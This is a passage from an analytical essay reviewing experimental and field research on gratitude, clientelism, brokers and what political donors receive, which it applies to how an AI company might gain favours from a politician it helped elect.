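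The elected leaders' gratitude cost them less than a dollar a round on average, though, and it became less common as the session went on. The result may also be fragile. When an editor of the journal reran the experiment with participants from Spain, appointed leaders were more generous than elected ones. Drazen and Ozbay suspect that cultural differences explain this, but it is just as reasonable to conclude that the effect of being elected is small or unreliable.

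### Gratitude against re-election

Real leaders usually want another term, and they may need support from different people than those who helped them last time. Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay (2020), in *Reciprocity versus Reelection*, studied this conflict in a game with 300 students.

Each round had one candidate and two voters. The first voter could pay to elect the candidate, who then divided $15 between the two voters. Next, the second voter could pay to re-elect her, and if he did, she divided another $10. The computer also secretly assigned the candidate one of the two voters, and she earned a dollar for every dollar she gave him.

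The important cases are those in which the candidate's private interest lay with the second voter but the first voter had put her in office. Every dollar she gave the first voter then cost her a dollar. Dalmia and his colleagues varied the price of voting and whether the second voter could see how she had divided the $15 before he decided whether to re-elect her. On average, these candidates gave the first voter:

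| Price of voting | Second voter could not see the division | Second voter could see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | $4.93 | $2.82 |
| $1 | $2.59 | $3.50 |

When voting cost $6, candidates repaid the first voter 43 percent less if the second voter was watching. A second voter who saw a lot of money going to the first would suspect that the candidate was not on his side, and he would not spend $6 to keep her in office unless he was fairly confident that she was. When voting cost $1, he could take a chance on her, so candidates had less reason to hold back. The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance.

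The second voters were right to pay attention. When voting cost $6 and they could see the division, they refused to re-elect 56 percent of the candidates whose private interest matched the first voter's, but only 14 percent of those whose interest matched the second voter's.

Many candidates still showed gratitude when it conflicted with their ambition. Even when voting was expensive and the second voter was watching, 68 percent of the candidates who stood to lose by giving the first voter something did so anyway.

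Some of what the candidates gave was ordinary generosity. When voting cost $6 and the division of the pot was secret, candidates whose interest lay with the first voter gave the second voter 21 percent of the first pot, before he had done anything for them. After he re-elected them, they gave him 33 percent of the second pot. The difference of 12 percentage points is a better estimate of repayment than the full 33 percent. When voting cost $1, the shares were 9 and 16 percent, a difference of 7 points. Candidates seem to have repaid the favour more when it cost the voter more, as Gouldner would have predicted.

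The main lesson for an AI company is that repayment depends on what other voters think of the company. If a children's hospital had helped the governor win, she could thank it in public and few voters would hold that against her. If most voters distrust AI companies, they will take a veto on the company's behalf as a sign that she is on its side. The more unpopular the company, the more votes she loses by repaying it, and she will hold back most when she needs people who would stay at home without a good reason to vote for her.

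An unpopular helper therefore has a strong interest in secrecy. When voting was expensive, candidates gave the first voter $2.11 more if nobody could see them do it, which gives a company another reason to prefer favours that stay out of the news. The company also gains if voters never learn that it helped a politician's campaign, because they then can't infer anything from a favour she does for it.

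By the same reasoning, a governor who is grateful to an unpopular company may find it easiest to show her gratitude in the last year of her final term, when she needs neither the voters nor the company.

### Favours from a machine

The favours in all of these experiments came from people. A politician whose campaign relied on an AI system might feel less grateful for its help than for a person's, or might feel grateful to someone else.

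Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, had participants search for information with a computer's help and then asked them to do a tedious task for a computer. People did more work for the computer that had just helped them than for an identical one across the room. Karpus and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a human or an AI partner. The players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but they were less willing to return its cooperation and more willing to exploit it.

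The two findings are compatible, because Fogg and Nass compared one machine with another, while Karpus and colleagues compared machines with people. People may feel that they owe a helpful computer something, but much less than they owe a helpful person. Both experiments predate today's conversational models, which may inspire warmer feelings than a search tool from the 1990s did.

If politicians resemble these participants, an operator would earn more gratitude by sending people along with the software. The governor would remember the four engineers who worked in her office better than the model that ranked her voters, and she could be grateful to them without deciding whether she could owe an AI system anything.

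### Stakes, strangers and rivals

Students in Munich earned about €12.50 for an hour, and those in the re-election game about $24. Both the favour and the repayment are far larger in politics. A company that helps decide an election has given the governor her career, which should inspire more gratitude than a gift of two tokens. But a veto can also end that career, and the extra rounds in Munich suggest that gratitude does not grow as fast as the harm from repaying.

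The experiments probably understate gratitude because the participants were anonymous. The Munich decision makers repaid sellers whom they could not identify and would not knowingly meet again. A candidate who has spent six months with a company's engineers knows them by name, and perhaps knows them well.

The lack of rivals, by contrast, may make gifts look more influential in the laboratory than they are in politics. Malmendier and Schmidt let only one seller give a gift in each round because they thought two gifts might cancel out. A real governor has also accepted help from unions, donors, volunteers and her party, some of whom may have written the liability bill. If she owes favours to both sides, gratitude may not push her either way. Her opponent will also look for signs that she has been bought, and reporters will print them, whereas the client in the disclosure experiment could not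 tell anyone else what he had seen.

Most of these games leave out political parties too. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (2026) describes three studies in which participants played with a real person who shared their party, supported the other one or had no known affiliation. In two of the studies, players gained nothing material by refusing to repay a partner's trust, so those who refused a political opponent had some other motive. If polarisation weakens reciprocity, as the title suggests, an AI company identified with one party could get little in return for helping a candidate from the other.

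The experiments are least informative about how delay affects repayment. The Munich students played twenty rounds in about an hour, so they repaid each gift within minutes of receiving it. The governor's bill arrives a year after her election, by which time other people have done her favours and the engineers have left.

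## Field studies of clientelism

Outside the laboratory, people who accept a favour have time to forget it and a chance to cheat. A party worker might give a voter a bag of food a week before she votes in secret, and no court will enforce her promise to vote for the party. Parties in many poorer countries still hand out food, medicine and cash before elections, so either something makes voters keep their promises or the parties waste a lot of money.

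Some political scientists think people who accept favours from a party vote for it because the party finds out how they voted and punishes those who break the deal. Others think these voters feel they owe the party something. If an AI company did favours for a governor, it would be relying on her dependence or fear under the first explanation, and on her gratitude under the second.

### Watching how people vote

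Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, treated the exchange between a party and a voter as a game that repeats at every election. If the party catches a voter who took its food but voted for someone else, it never gives her anything again. Stokes and her colleagues asked an organiser for the Peronists, Argentina's main clientelist party, how she responded when she suspected someone of this. "He's dead," she said. "He died, forever."

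Suppose the food is worth b to a voter who slightly prefers another party, her patience is δ, and the party has a chance q of catching her if she cheats. In Stokes's model, she sells her vote if going against her own preference costs her no more than λb, where

λ = qδ/(1 − δ + qδ).

If δ is 0.9 and the party catches every cheat, λ is 0.9. If it catches only one in ten, λ is about 0.47. A party with poor information keeps about half of its hold over a patient voter, because at every election she risks being caught and losing all later gifts.

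Parties have found many ways to improve their chances of learning how people voted. Before the 1890s, American parties printed their own ballots on paper of different colours or weights, so that their workers could see which one a voter put in the box. New Jersey's early voting machines made clicking noises that gave away the voter's choice. Argentine parties were still printing ballots when Stokes did her research, and one organiser described handing them to voters in the taxi to the polls so that nobody had time to swap them. Another organiser said you could tell that a neighbour had voted against you if he couldn't look you in the eye on election day.

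Stokes tested the theory with a survey of 1,920 Argentine voters. She estimated that a poor Peronist sympathiser had a 13 percent chance of receiving a gift and saying that it had influenced her vote if she got her ballot from a party worker, compared with 7 percent if she got it from the booth. People in smaller towns, where neighbours know more about each other, were also more likely to receive gifts.

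This evidence is indirect. Party workers may have given both ballots and food to people who would have voted for the party anyway, although the organisers told Stokes that they concentrated on waverers. Nearly 60 percent of people who received Peronist gifts rated the party "good", but in the model a party gains nothing by paying people who already prefer it. The survey also did not track whether the party cut off voters who cheated.

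Parties may not need to check many votes if voters believe their votes can be checked. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* used a survey experiment in Mexico and found that receiving goods from a candidate made voters less confident that the ballot was secret. Voters may reason that candidates wouldn't buy votes they couldn't check.

### Choosing people who repay

In *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, Finan and Schechter (2011) looked for a sense of obligation in 15 villages in Paraguay. Villagers had played an anonymous trust game in 2002. The first player had 8,000 guaraníes, about $1.60, and could send some or all of it to the second player. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The second player had to say in advance how much she would return for each amount she might receive.

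A generous person might return a lot regardless of how much she was sent. Finan and Schechter therefore measured reciprocity as the share a player returned when the first player had sent at least half of his money, minus the share she returned when he had sent only a quarter. Someone who returned 40 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second would score 0.10. The average score was 0.043.

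Finan and Schechter could match 140 players to a 2007 survey about the previous year's municipal elections. About 23 percent of them said that a party had offered them money, food, medicine or something similar. People who were one standard deviation more reciprocal were about ten percentage points more likely to have received an offer, a rise of 44 percent. The pattern held after controlling for wealth, education, party loyalty, altruism and attitudes to risk.

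To find out how a party could know which villagers were reciprocal, the researchers interviewed 38 of the 43 middlemen working in ten of the villages. On average, the middlemen had lived in their village for 39 years and had done this work for 18. They could name 84 percent of their neighbours' spouses, and their guesses about neighbours' schooling were nearly as accurate as identical twins' reports about each other. They were much worse at guessing how much a neighbour had given away in a separate game, with a correlation of only 0.08 between guesses and actual amounts. But they did better than chance at identifying neighbours who would always punish someone for putting them in a difficult situation.

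These results show whom the parties approached, but not how those people voted. A middleman might seek out grateful neighbours but be wrong about how they vote. He might also be paying his own party's supporters to turn out, and reciprocal people would be cheaper to persuade to do that too. Finan and Schechter tested repayment only in a footnote, using 22 people who had accepted something from a party. The more reciprocal ones were more likely to say that they had voted for that party. The abstract of an earlier draft (Finan and Schechter 2010) presented this as a main finding.

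*Brokering Votes with Information Spread via Social Networks* (Duarte, Finan and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to measuring repayment. It found that middlemen looked for people who tend to return favours mainly among villagers who had not registered with their party, and learned about them through gossip. These villagers were then more likely to say that they supported the middleman's party. The middlemen ignored this trait in registered members of their own party.

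An AI company could choose candidates in the same way. Politicians leave a long public record of which backers they stood by, and a company that helped only the loyal ones would get more in return than it would from the average politician. It would gain most by helping loyal politicians who disagree with it, since its allies would already be on its side.

### Obligation and price

Research in Mexico also supports the idea that favours create obligation. Lawson and Greene (2014), in *Making clientelism work*, attribute voters' compliance to norms of reciprocity. *Deep Politics*, an ethnography of two Mexican communities, found that people took reciprocity so much for granted that the local networks rarely needed coercion. Hagene (2014), in *Political Clientelism in Mexico*, studied a village in Mexico City where the network helped residents solve problems with the state. Clients and brokers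 there distinguished clientelism from vote buying and did not consider the two equally legitimate. *Brokers courting voters* reports that brokers in a Philippine village in 2016 gave people money as a reward for joining an alliance, not as payment for a vote.

If politicians think similarly, a company may earn more loyalty by helping a governor's office with its work all year than by paying for advertisements just before an election.

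But interviews from Paraguay in an appendix to Finan and Schechter's paper suggest that voters' gratitude is fragile. A municipal worker complained that a party could look after someone for a year, fail to bring him medicine five days before the election, and lose his vote. A former congressman described a primary in which one candidate's money arrived late, and the other side's operatives, who were waiting on the corner, bought the votes. These voters were responding to the next favour, and they could get it from someone else.

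A health ministry employee in the same interviews said that rural people kept their word while most people in town went with the highest bidder. A state legislature may be more like a village than a town, because its members and lobbyists meet repeatedly and hear about each other's broken promises.

### Taking the gift and voting otherwise

Hicken and Nathan doubted that strict trades are common and found little evidence that parties monitor and punish individual voters. Politicians also hand out gifts where they know they can't enforce anything. Apolitical's *Debunking 4 myths about vote buying* lists as a myth the belief that gift-giving and reciprocity sustain clientelism.

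*Politics in Poor Places* (Golden, Wolton and Nazrullaeva 2020) presents evidence from many countries that casts doubt on whether clientelism gets politicians re-elected. Analyses that pool earlier studies find that paying people to turn out has no effect. In *The Machine Works*, Greene attributes this finding to how researchers measure the payments. They often combine payments for voting, for staying at home and for switching parties, and the effects of the first two could cancel out.

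Some offers to voters need no enforcement. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) describes a candidate for governor of the State of Mexico whose campaign gave out more than two million cards in 2011. The cards would pay for benefits such as scholarships and health care only if he won, so their holders had a reason to vote for him even if nobody checked their votes. Singapore's government openly gave priority in housing improvements to constituencies that had elected the ruling party, and it needed only the district results to do so. An AI company could likewise say that it would build a data centre only if a friendly governor won. The governor would then have a reason to stay friendly, even without a private bargain.

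Zambia's 2021 election shows how badly a patron can misjudge its clients. President Edgar Lungu's party, the Patriotic Front, gave out cash, food and clothing. His government also nationalised a large copper company, at a cost of more than $1.5 billion, after union leaders threatened to withhold their members' votes. Shortly before the election, the president of the mineworkers' union told Lungu, "we will give you our vote." Lungu predicted he would win by more than 500,000 votes, but he lost to Hakainde Hichilema by almost a million, with 39 percent of the vote to Hichilema's 59 percent. Hichilema more than doubled his vote in the Copperbelt, the mining province.

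Musonda (2023), in *He who laughs last laughs the loudest*, observed voters who took gifts from the Patriotic Front while hiding their plans to vote against it. They called this *donchi-kubeba*, "don't tell them", and the Patriotic Front had itself urged voters to do it to the previous ruling party in 2011. After a meeting where everyone had danced to the party's songs, some of the dancers went to a bar and told the barman to turn the same music off. A man at a rally for miners said he had come to collect "the money they stole from us". People who think a gift already belongs to them have no reason to feel grateful for it.

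The party's violence made it harder to tell who was loyal, because opposition supporters wore the party's colours to stay safe. One of Lungu's ministers admitted to Musonda that he was giving the opposition money and information. A company that frightened politicians might also struggle to tell who was loyal, since legislators could praise it in public while quietly helping to draft a bill against it.

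Musonda's interviews cannot show how many people took gifts and then voted against Lungu, or whether he would have done even worse without the gifts. Zambia had also defaulted on its debts and had high inflation. But the unions got their nationalisation before the election. *Clientelism from the Client's Perspective* notes that political scientists have begun to see clients as more active in these exchanges. A candidate could treat an AI company the way the miners treated Lungu, by promising to oppose a liability bill and accepting help until election day.

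### Brokers

An AI company that wins votes for a governor resembles a broker as well as a patron. Brokers know things about voters that candidates don't, and candidates can't easily tell how many votes a broker delivered.

In Paraguay, brokers were essential to campaigns but earned little. Duarte and colleagues report wages of $50 to $100 a month for the two to four months around an election. Some brokers hoped for public jobs, but there were too few for all of them. Pay was probably low because no single broker was essential. Finan and Schechter counted 43 brokers in ten villages, and parties usually had several in each, so a candidate who lost one could rely on the others. Campaigns could similarly come to depend on AI developers as a group while each developer had little leverage.

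Brokers could also profit from the money that candidates gave them to buy votes. They did not have to account for it, because nobody could sign a receipt for a bought vote. Polling stations mixed voters from several villages, so a candidate could not see how a broker's village had voted.

Stokes and colleagues built a theory of clientelism on this problem. In their theory, brokers keep some of what the party gives them for voters, and their aims differ from those of the party's leaders. A broker who wants to look effective may fill a rally with loyal supporters, who are easy to recruit, even if the party would win more votes by courting undecided voters. Stokes and colleagues asked Argentine brokers in a survey how many brokers in ten kept benefits for themselves and how many gave people benefits in exchange for attending rallies.

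A company that sells campaign software faces the same temptation. It can report thousands of friendly conversations with voters who already supported the candidate, and if she wins, she may feel indebted for votes she would have won anyway. A more suspicious candidate might doubt even the votes the company did win for her.

Brokers gain leverage if they can leave and take their voters with them. Novaes (2018) studied brokers in Brazil who switch sides, and in the Mexico City village that Hagene studied, one candidate who was also a patron changed parties a few months before the 2012 election. A nurse in Paraguay described a more casual version, in which a man would turn up with 30 people's identity cards and offer their votes for 10,000 guaraníes each. When she asked whom the 30 people planned to vote for, he said they didn't know.

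Whether an AI company could do this depends on whether the company or the candidate has the relationship with voters. A campaign that loses its software supplier still has its voter list and volunteers. But if voters ask a company's assistant about politics every day, the company keeps that audience when it falls out with a candidate, and the audience may include many people the candidate's supporters never meet. Parties in Paraguay valued this kind of reach. The brokers they recruited were much better connected than other villagers to people outside the party, but no better connected to people inside it.

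Software can also replace brokers. In Venezuela, a database called Maisanta recorded voters' political preferences. Stokes and colleagues compared these records with who benefited from social programmes. A party with such a database needs fewer long-time village residents as brokers, though it may come to depend on whoever runs the database.

Parties can eventually drop expensive brokers. Stokes and colleagues argue that party leaders in Britain and the United States turned against their own machines as larger electorates and other changes made buying votes less worthwhile than appealing to voters through policies. Politicians who resent a powerful AI supplier could also act against it once they had another way to reach voters, and they could do so by passing a law, which a candidate in a Paraguayan village could not.

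### Politicians as clients

A governor signs and vetoes bills in public, so a patron can see whether she kept her side of a deal, much as a coloured ballot shows how someone voted. This puts q, the probability of detecting a broken deal in Stokes's formula, close to 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, raising q from 0.1 to 1 would nearly double the largest favour a patron could demand.

Stokes's model also predicts that buying votes is easier when the parties have similar policies, because voters give up less by switching. Paraguay's main parties differ little, which may be one reason small gifts matter there. The same should apply to a politician's decisions. A governor gives up little by granting a favour on a technical question about AI that neither party has taken a position on, and much more if her party has campaigned on the issue.

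Gifts work best on people who need them. In Stokes's estimates, the chance of receiving a gift and letting it influence one's vote was 13 percent for the poorest voters and 0.2 percent for the richest. A governor needs votes rather than food, and in a close race she may want them as badly as a poor family wants medicine, so she may not be much harder to buy than a poor voter.

*Poverty, social networks, and clientelism*, which draws on a survey of 900 voters in a Philippine city, argues that poor people without access to formal networks come to rely more on vote buying that reaches them through informal ones. A governor has more places to turn for favours, including a party, donors, unions and several software firms, and most of them would be glad to help her if she quarrelled with one company.

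A company would also find it harder to punish a governor who breaks her promise. The Peronist organiser could cut off a disloyal neighbour forever and lose only one vote. A company cannot cut off a sitting governor, because she will go on signing bills and issuing permits that affect it. It will probably try to repair the relationship, and if she expects this, she has less to fear from breaking her promise.

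The politician must also believe that the company will still be there at the next election. In Peru in 1985, a party without local roots opened a soup kitchen in a poor part of Lima shortly before a national election. Residents guessed correctly that it would disappear afterwards, so it did not win them over. An AI company that first appears in state politics in an election year may get the same reception.

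Clients sometimes return a favour by overlooking misconduct. For *Value for Money* (2018), Leight, Foarta and colleagues ran voting games in the United States and Kenya in which a politician could take money from a shared fund. Voters who had received a payment let the politician take more before they voted against her, even though she had neither provided the payment nor chosen who got it. Voters who received nothing while others were paid became stricter. The payments had the largest effect when everyone received one. A legislature might therefore be slow to investigate a company that had lent engineers to candidates of both parties, because few members would resent being left out.

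Finally, a governor, unlike a poor voter who sells her vote, has to answer to the people who elected her, and they can see a veto as easily as the company can. Candidates in the re-election game that Dalmia and colleagues ran sometimes held back for this reason. The secret ballot lets Zambian miners take a party's money and vote as they like. A governor's veto is public, so she has no such protection from the company, but this also gives her an excuse, since she can tell the company that she would lose the next election if she used the veto.

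## What political donors measurably get

The evidence that political donors get meetings and contracts is much better than the evidence that they get laws. If a governor refuses to veto a bill because she says voters would punish her, a company that helped elect her might not accept that excuse, but it may have no way to change her mind. Donors may often be disappointed like this. To find out what donors get, researchers compare public records of donations with share prices and government contracts, or test how officials treat donors who ask for a meeting.

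### Meetings

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, emailed 191 offices in the House of Representatives, all belonging to one party, to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. Each email asked the office to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. Each email called these visitors either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents", chosen at random.

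| Share of offices that arranged a meeting with | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| the member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but a large difference to who attended. The percentages are based on small numbers, with eight offices offering donors a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff and three offering constituents the same. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but the gap in meetings with members alone could have.

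Gratitude probably explains little of this, because the emails did not say that the visitors had given to that particular member, though some staff may have assumed so. Others may have hoped for a donation, or wanted to keep one from going to an opponent, a fear Chamon and Kaplan describe. Kalla and Broockman add that staff might have expected donors to know or care more about the bill.

A meeting is also a small favour. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the experiment. They came in equal proportions from both groups, and several had never answered the emails. A meeting may be worth more to an AI company, because legislators who know little about the technology may rely on what its developers tell them.

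Donors seem to gain most where officials' time is scarce. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, reports an experiment with public records requests in five American states that found no evidence that cities gave donors better access. A clerk can answer those requests, but meeting a legislator takes up the legislator's own time. *Access Scarcity, Legislative Generalization, and the Business-Oriented Shift of the Congressional Agenda* argues that businesses now want far more of this time than members of Congress have, so members take up new subjects to attract donations from businesses that cannot reach the members who already specialise in those subjects. If so, legislators may take up AI before an AI company has done anything for them.

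### Share prices

If a friendly politician is worth something to a company, its share price should rise when she unexpectedly wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch tested this with data from nearly 19,000 American elections, and they summarise the results in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. They looked at firms that had given to only one of the two candidates, and compared those whose candidate narrowly won with those whose candidate narrowly lost. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), the average gain from a win was 0.05 percent of the firm's value, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent.

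This is a small share of a firm's value, but it could still be a very good return on a donation. The median firm in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of 0.05 percent would be worth $500,000, more than 130 times the donation. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.3 percent is $3 billion, although we can infer little about a company that size from an average across thousands of firms. *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2018) points out that about 95 percent of firms listed in the United States have never contributed to a campaign, so most do not behave as if donations were a bargain.

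Akey (2013) found much larger gains in a draft paper, *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*. He studied special elections, which fill seats in Congress that fall vacant between general elections. Within three to seven days of a close special election, the value of firms that had backed the winner rose 1.7 to 6.8 percent relative to that of firms that had backed the loser. There was no such gap after races that were not close, probably because investors already knew who would win.

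In principle, both designs measure the same thing. Suppose a friend in Congress is worth 2 percent of a firm's value, and investors give her an even chance of winning. Before the vote, the share price includes half of that, or 1 percent. It then rises by about 1 percent if she wins and falls by about 1 percent if she loses, so the gap between a winner's backer and a loser's backer is the full 2 percent.

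The two designs cover different races. In a general election, voters fill hundreds of seats on the same day and may change which party controls Congress, so Akey argues that it is hard to attribute a change in a share price to any one result. A special election usually happens alone. But this noise should make an estimate less precise, not smaller, and Fowler and his colleagues had enough races to get a precise one. The gap also isn't explained by their including state legislators, who can do less for a national firm than a member of Congress can, because they found no gain when they looked only at senators or governors.

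Chance may explain more of it. Close special elections are rare, so a few races, or unrelated news about a few firms, could produce a large difference. Fowler and his colleagues also found no gain when they tracked betting odds in 119 Senate races, which were not all close. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the value of an ordinary donation.

Akey thought his figures were too large to come from donations of a few thousand dollars. The firms he studied spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress, so a donation may simply be a sign that a firm had a wider relationship with a politician. His example is John Thune, who had worked as a lobbyist for a railroad before he narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004 with a contribution from the company. In his first year, he added a provision to a transport bill that let the railroad apply for nearly $2.5 billion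 in federal funding. He presumably favoured the railroad before it gave him any money, so it looks more like the railroad funded an ally than like he repaid a donation. The railroad never got the funding, because another government body judged the risk to taxpayers too high.

Neither design can detect influence over both candidates. If an AI company has frightened both of them into opposing a liability bill, it gains the same whoever wins, so the election result will not move its share price.

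In May 2001, Senator Jim Jeffords unexpectedly left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Jayachandran (2004), in *The Jeffords Effect*, found that large firms lost 0.8 percent of their value that week for every $250,000 in "soft money" they had given to the Republicans in the previous election cycle, or about $180 million for a firm of average size in her sample. Firms could then give soft money to parties without limit. Jayachandran could not tell whether the donations had influenced Republicans or had gone to politicians who already agreed with the firms.

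*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) examined corporate donors' share prices on days when the rules on donations changed. In 2003, for instance, the Supreme Court surprised many people by upholding a ban on soft money. If heavy donors had been buying valuable favours, their share prices should have fallen, but the researchers found no sign of this.

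These two results favour selection. Firms lost value when the politicians they supported lost power, but not when corporate donations were banned. The second result is less convincing because donors soon found other outlets for their money. Some firms may also have been relieved that parties could no longer press them for donations.

### Contracts

The clearest evidence of repayment comes from Latin America, where researchers have compared lists of donors with lists of government contractors. In *The Spoils of Victory* (2014), Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson studied firms that gave to candidates for Brazil's lower house. When a candidate of the ruling Workers' Party won, firms specialising in public works could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their contributions. Donors to the party's coalition partners gained nothing measurable. Boas and colleagues conclude that the party used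 this spending to strengthen itself. An AI company might likewise gain more from favours owed by a governing party than from favours owed by any one of its politicians.

In Colombia, mayors sign all of a town's contracts. Ruiz found in *The Power of Money* that donors to candidates who barely won were more than twice as likely to receive a contract as donors to candidates who barely lost. Mayors rewarded their donors with many small contracts, which cost twice as much as similar contracts with other firms.

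Close-election comparisons like these cannot rule out selection. Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz (2022), in *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the money by using rules that set different donation limits for different towns. Where the rules allowed larger donations, the winner's donors received more contracts. Those contracts also ran over budget more often, and the value of the overruns rose by 214 percent, according to the paper's summary. The looser limits did not seem to change who won, but they made winning candidates rely more on their largest donors, whom they then seem to have repaid as mayors.

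A politician can return a donor's favour more easily with a contract than with a law. A mayor can award a small contract alone, while a law needs the votes of colleagues who owe the donor nothing. The contract benefits only the donor, whereas a law that protects one AI company from liability also protects its competitors. The mayor can also award contracts gradually and stop if the donor becomes disloyal. Robinson and Verdier would expect this to make the exchange last longer. Few people read small contracts, so they get less scrutiny than legislators' votes, which journalists and campaigners check.

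Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño (2025), in *Pay-to-play*, support this explanation with Colombian records from 2012 to 2025. After an election, donors became 28 percent more likely to win contracts than people and firms that had not donated, but only where officials could award contracts without an open public tender.

The governor's veto has some features of each. She can issue it alone, but it is public and helps every AI developer in the state. In return for helping elect her, a company might get a small software contract with a state agency more easily than a veto.

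### Old debts or new payments

American business donors mostly don't stay loyal to a politician for years, as they might if they expected lasting gratitude. Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, studied what happens when a party loses many seats in Congress and some of its remaining members are forced off their committees. Industries overseen by those committees gave less to the members who lost their seats on them and more to their replacements from the other party. Groups loyal to a party gave more to its members who had lost their committee seats, apparently to help them win re-election.

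Conversely, Fouirnaies and Hall found that when state legislators joined a committee between 1988 and 2014, donations from the industries it dealt with rose by about 25 percent, while donations from other industries hardly changed. The increase was largest for insurance, which states regulate heavily, and there was none for defence. Committee members were already receiving more than other legislators from these industries before they joined, which suggests that selection and the purchase of access both play a part.

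In states that adopted term limits, interest groups stopped giving extra to the leaders who assign committee seats but still gave extra to committee members. A committee member can be useful to a donor within months, while a relationship with a leader may take years to benefit the donor.

This looks much more like an ongoing purchase of access than the repayment of an old debt. But donors' behaviour shows only what they expect from politicians. A legislator who has lost her committee seat may still be grateful but have nothing useful to give. An AI company that stopped helping her would save money, but she might remember its decision if she returned to power.

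Recent evidence suggests that donors still favour politicians who hold power. *Principled Pragmatism* (Meli and Gawehns, 2025) found that after the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, companies gave less to politicians whose conduct they wanted to disown, but kept giving relatively large sums to party leaders and members of influential committees. In 2026, retiring members of Congress were still asking lobbyists for money, which they could put into funds they would keep after leaving. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Departing Lawmakers Lean on Lobbyists for Cash* (2026), lobbyists and companies sometimes balked, partly because the retiring members might soon compete with them as lobbyists. Others paid because a donation could still get them time with someone in office.

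In Colombia, by contrast, Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño found that donors' advantage lasted even though only 3.7 percent of them gave again at the next election. People and firms that gave in 2015 received contracts worth 16.4 percent more than non-donors did under the mayor elected that year, and 13.9 percent more under the next mayor. Colombian mayors cannot serve two terms in a row, so the next mayor was a different person, who may have received none of the money. Donors to the runner-up gained about as much as donors to the winner.

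Gratitude cannot easily explain why a mayor would reward someone for helping a predecessor or a rival. More likely, the donation helped a firm get its first contracts, after which it knew the officials and the paperwork. But people may also donate in the same year that they decide to seek public work, in which case they would have won more contracts even without donating. The researchers found no sign that donors were pulling ahead before the election, but this does not rule out that they decided to seek public work during the election year.

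If the first explanation is right, a favour can create an advantage that lasts after the politician who granted it has left office. An AI company might win its first state contract because a governor was grateful, and keep it under her successors because agencies had reorganised their work around the company's system.

Scrutiny seems to work best before this happens. After Colombia's 2023 elections, the same researchers and their partners sent new mayors letters about the rules on giving contracts to donors. Donors became 30 percent less likely to receive contracts when the letter named the country's Inspector General as a recipient and included a list of local donors. Letters without both features did not change what mayors did. If mayors had been choosing these donors purely on merit, they would have had less reason to stop under scrutiny. The letters had no effect on contracts for people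 who had donated in earlier elections.

There is also some evidence that a returned favour can fund further donations. Rueda and Ruiz found that donors to winning candidates were more likely to keep donating if they had received a contract from the town. However, this cycle seems to grow slowly. Only 16 percent of the donors in *Pay-to-play* ever received a contract, and *Pay-to-play* estimates that the median return on a donation falls from 101 to 47 percent after hidden costs. That is still profitable, but most donors did not give again.

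### Helping allies do more

Interest groups may give to politicians to help their allies do more, not to create a debt. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that legislators have more causes than they have time to pursue, so lobbyists help those who already agree with them.

Suppose a legislator's staff have 100 hours to spare. She wants to pass a bill on rural hospitals, which would take 60 hours, and another to speed up permits for data centres, which would take 80. She cares more about the hospitals, so she leaves the permits for another year. An AI company then offers to do half the work on the permits bill. Her staff now need only 40 hours for it, so she can do both. The company gets the bill it wanted without changing her mind, and she may feel it has just helped her do her job.

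This explanation predicts much of what repayment predicts, such as donations to friendly legislators, meetings with donors and more work on donors' issues. But a company cannot use this kind of help to get a legislator to do something she opposes. It may not need to, because legislatures consider only a fraction of the bills that members would like to pass. A company that helps its allies get more done can therefore change the law without anyone owing it a favour.

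Donations in the AI industry can fit either account. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the legal maximum to several Republican members of Congress who had furthered the industry's interests. One was Brett Guthrie, who backed a moratorium on AI regulation. Altman may have been rewarding him, hoping for more support, or helping someone he agreed with stay in office.

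Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart by studying legislators who will not run again. Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, reasoned that a legislator who voted to please donors would return to her own views in her last term, when she no longer needed their money. They found no such change. This is evidence against the idea that legislators vote to secure future donations. It is not evidence against gratitude, which would also last into a final term, but shared views are the simpler explanation.

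Shared views can't explain the better meetings in the experiment with congressional offices, because the offices that were told about the donations were chosen at random. But staff may have given donors better meetings because they expected them to be more helpful, as Hall and Deardorff's explanation would suggest. The Colombian donation limits are better evidence of repayment, because they changed how much donors gave, apparently without changing who became mayor. A mayor's political beliefs also seem unlikely to lead him to overpay a particular builder.

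If firms' share prices do better when the candidates they gave to narrowly win than when they narrowly lose, the winners may be grateful or may simply have agreed with the firms already. Finding no difference is evidence against both explanations. Fowler and his colleagues' result implies that one more friendly politician of either kind adds very little to the value of an average firm.

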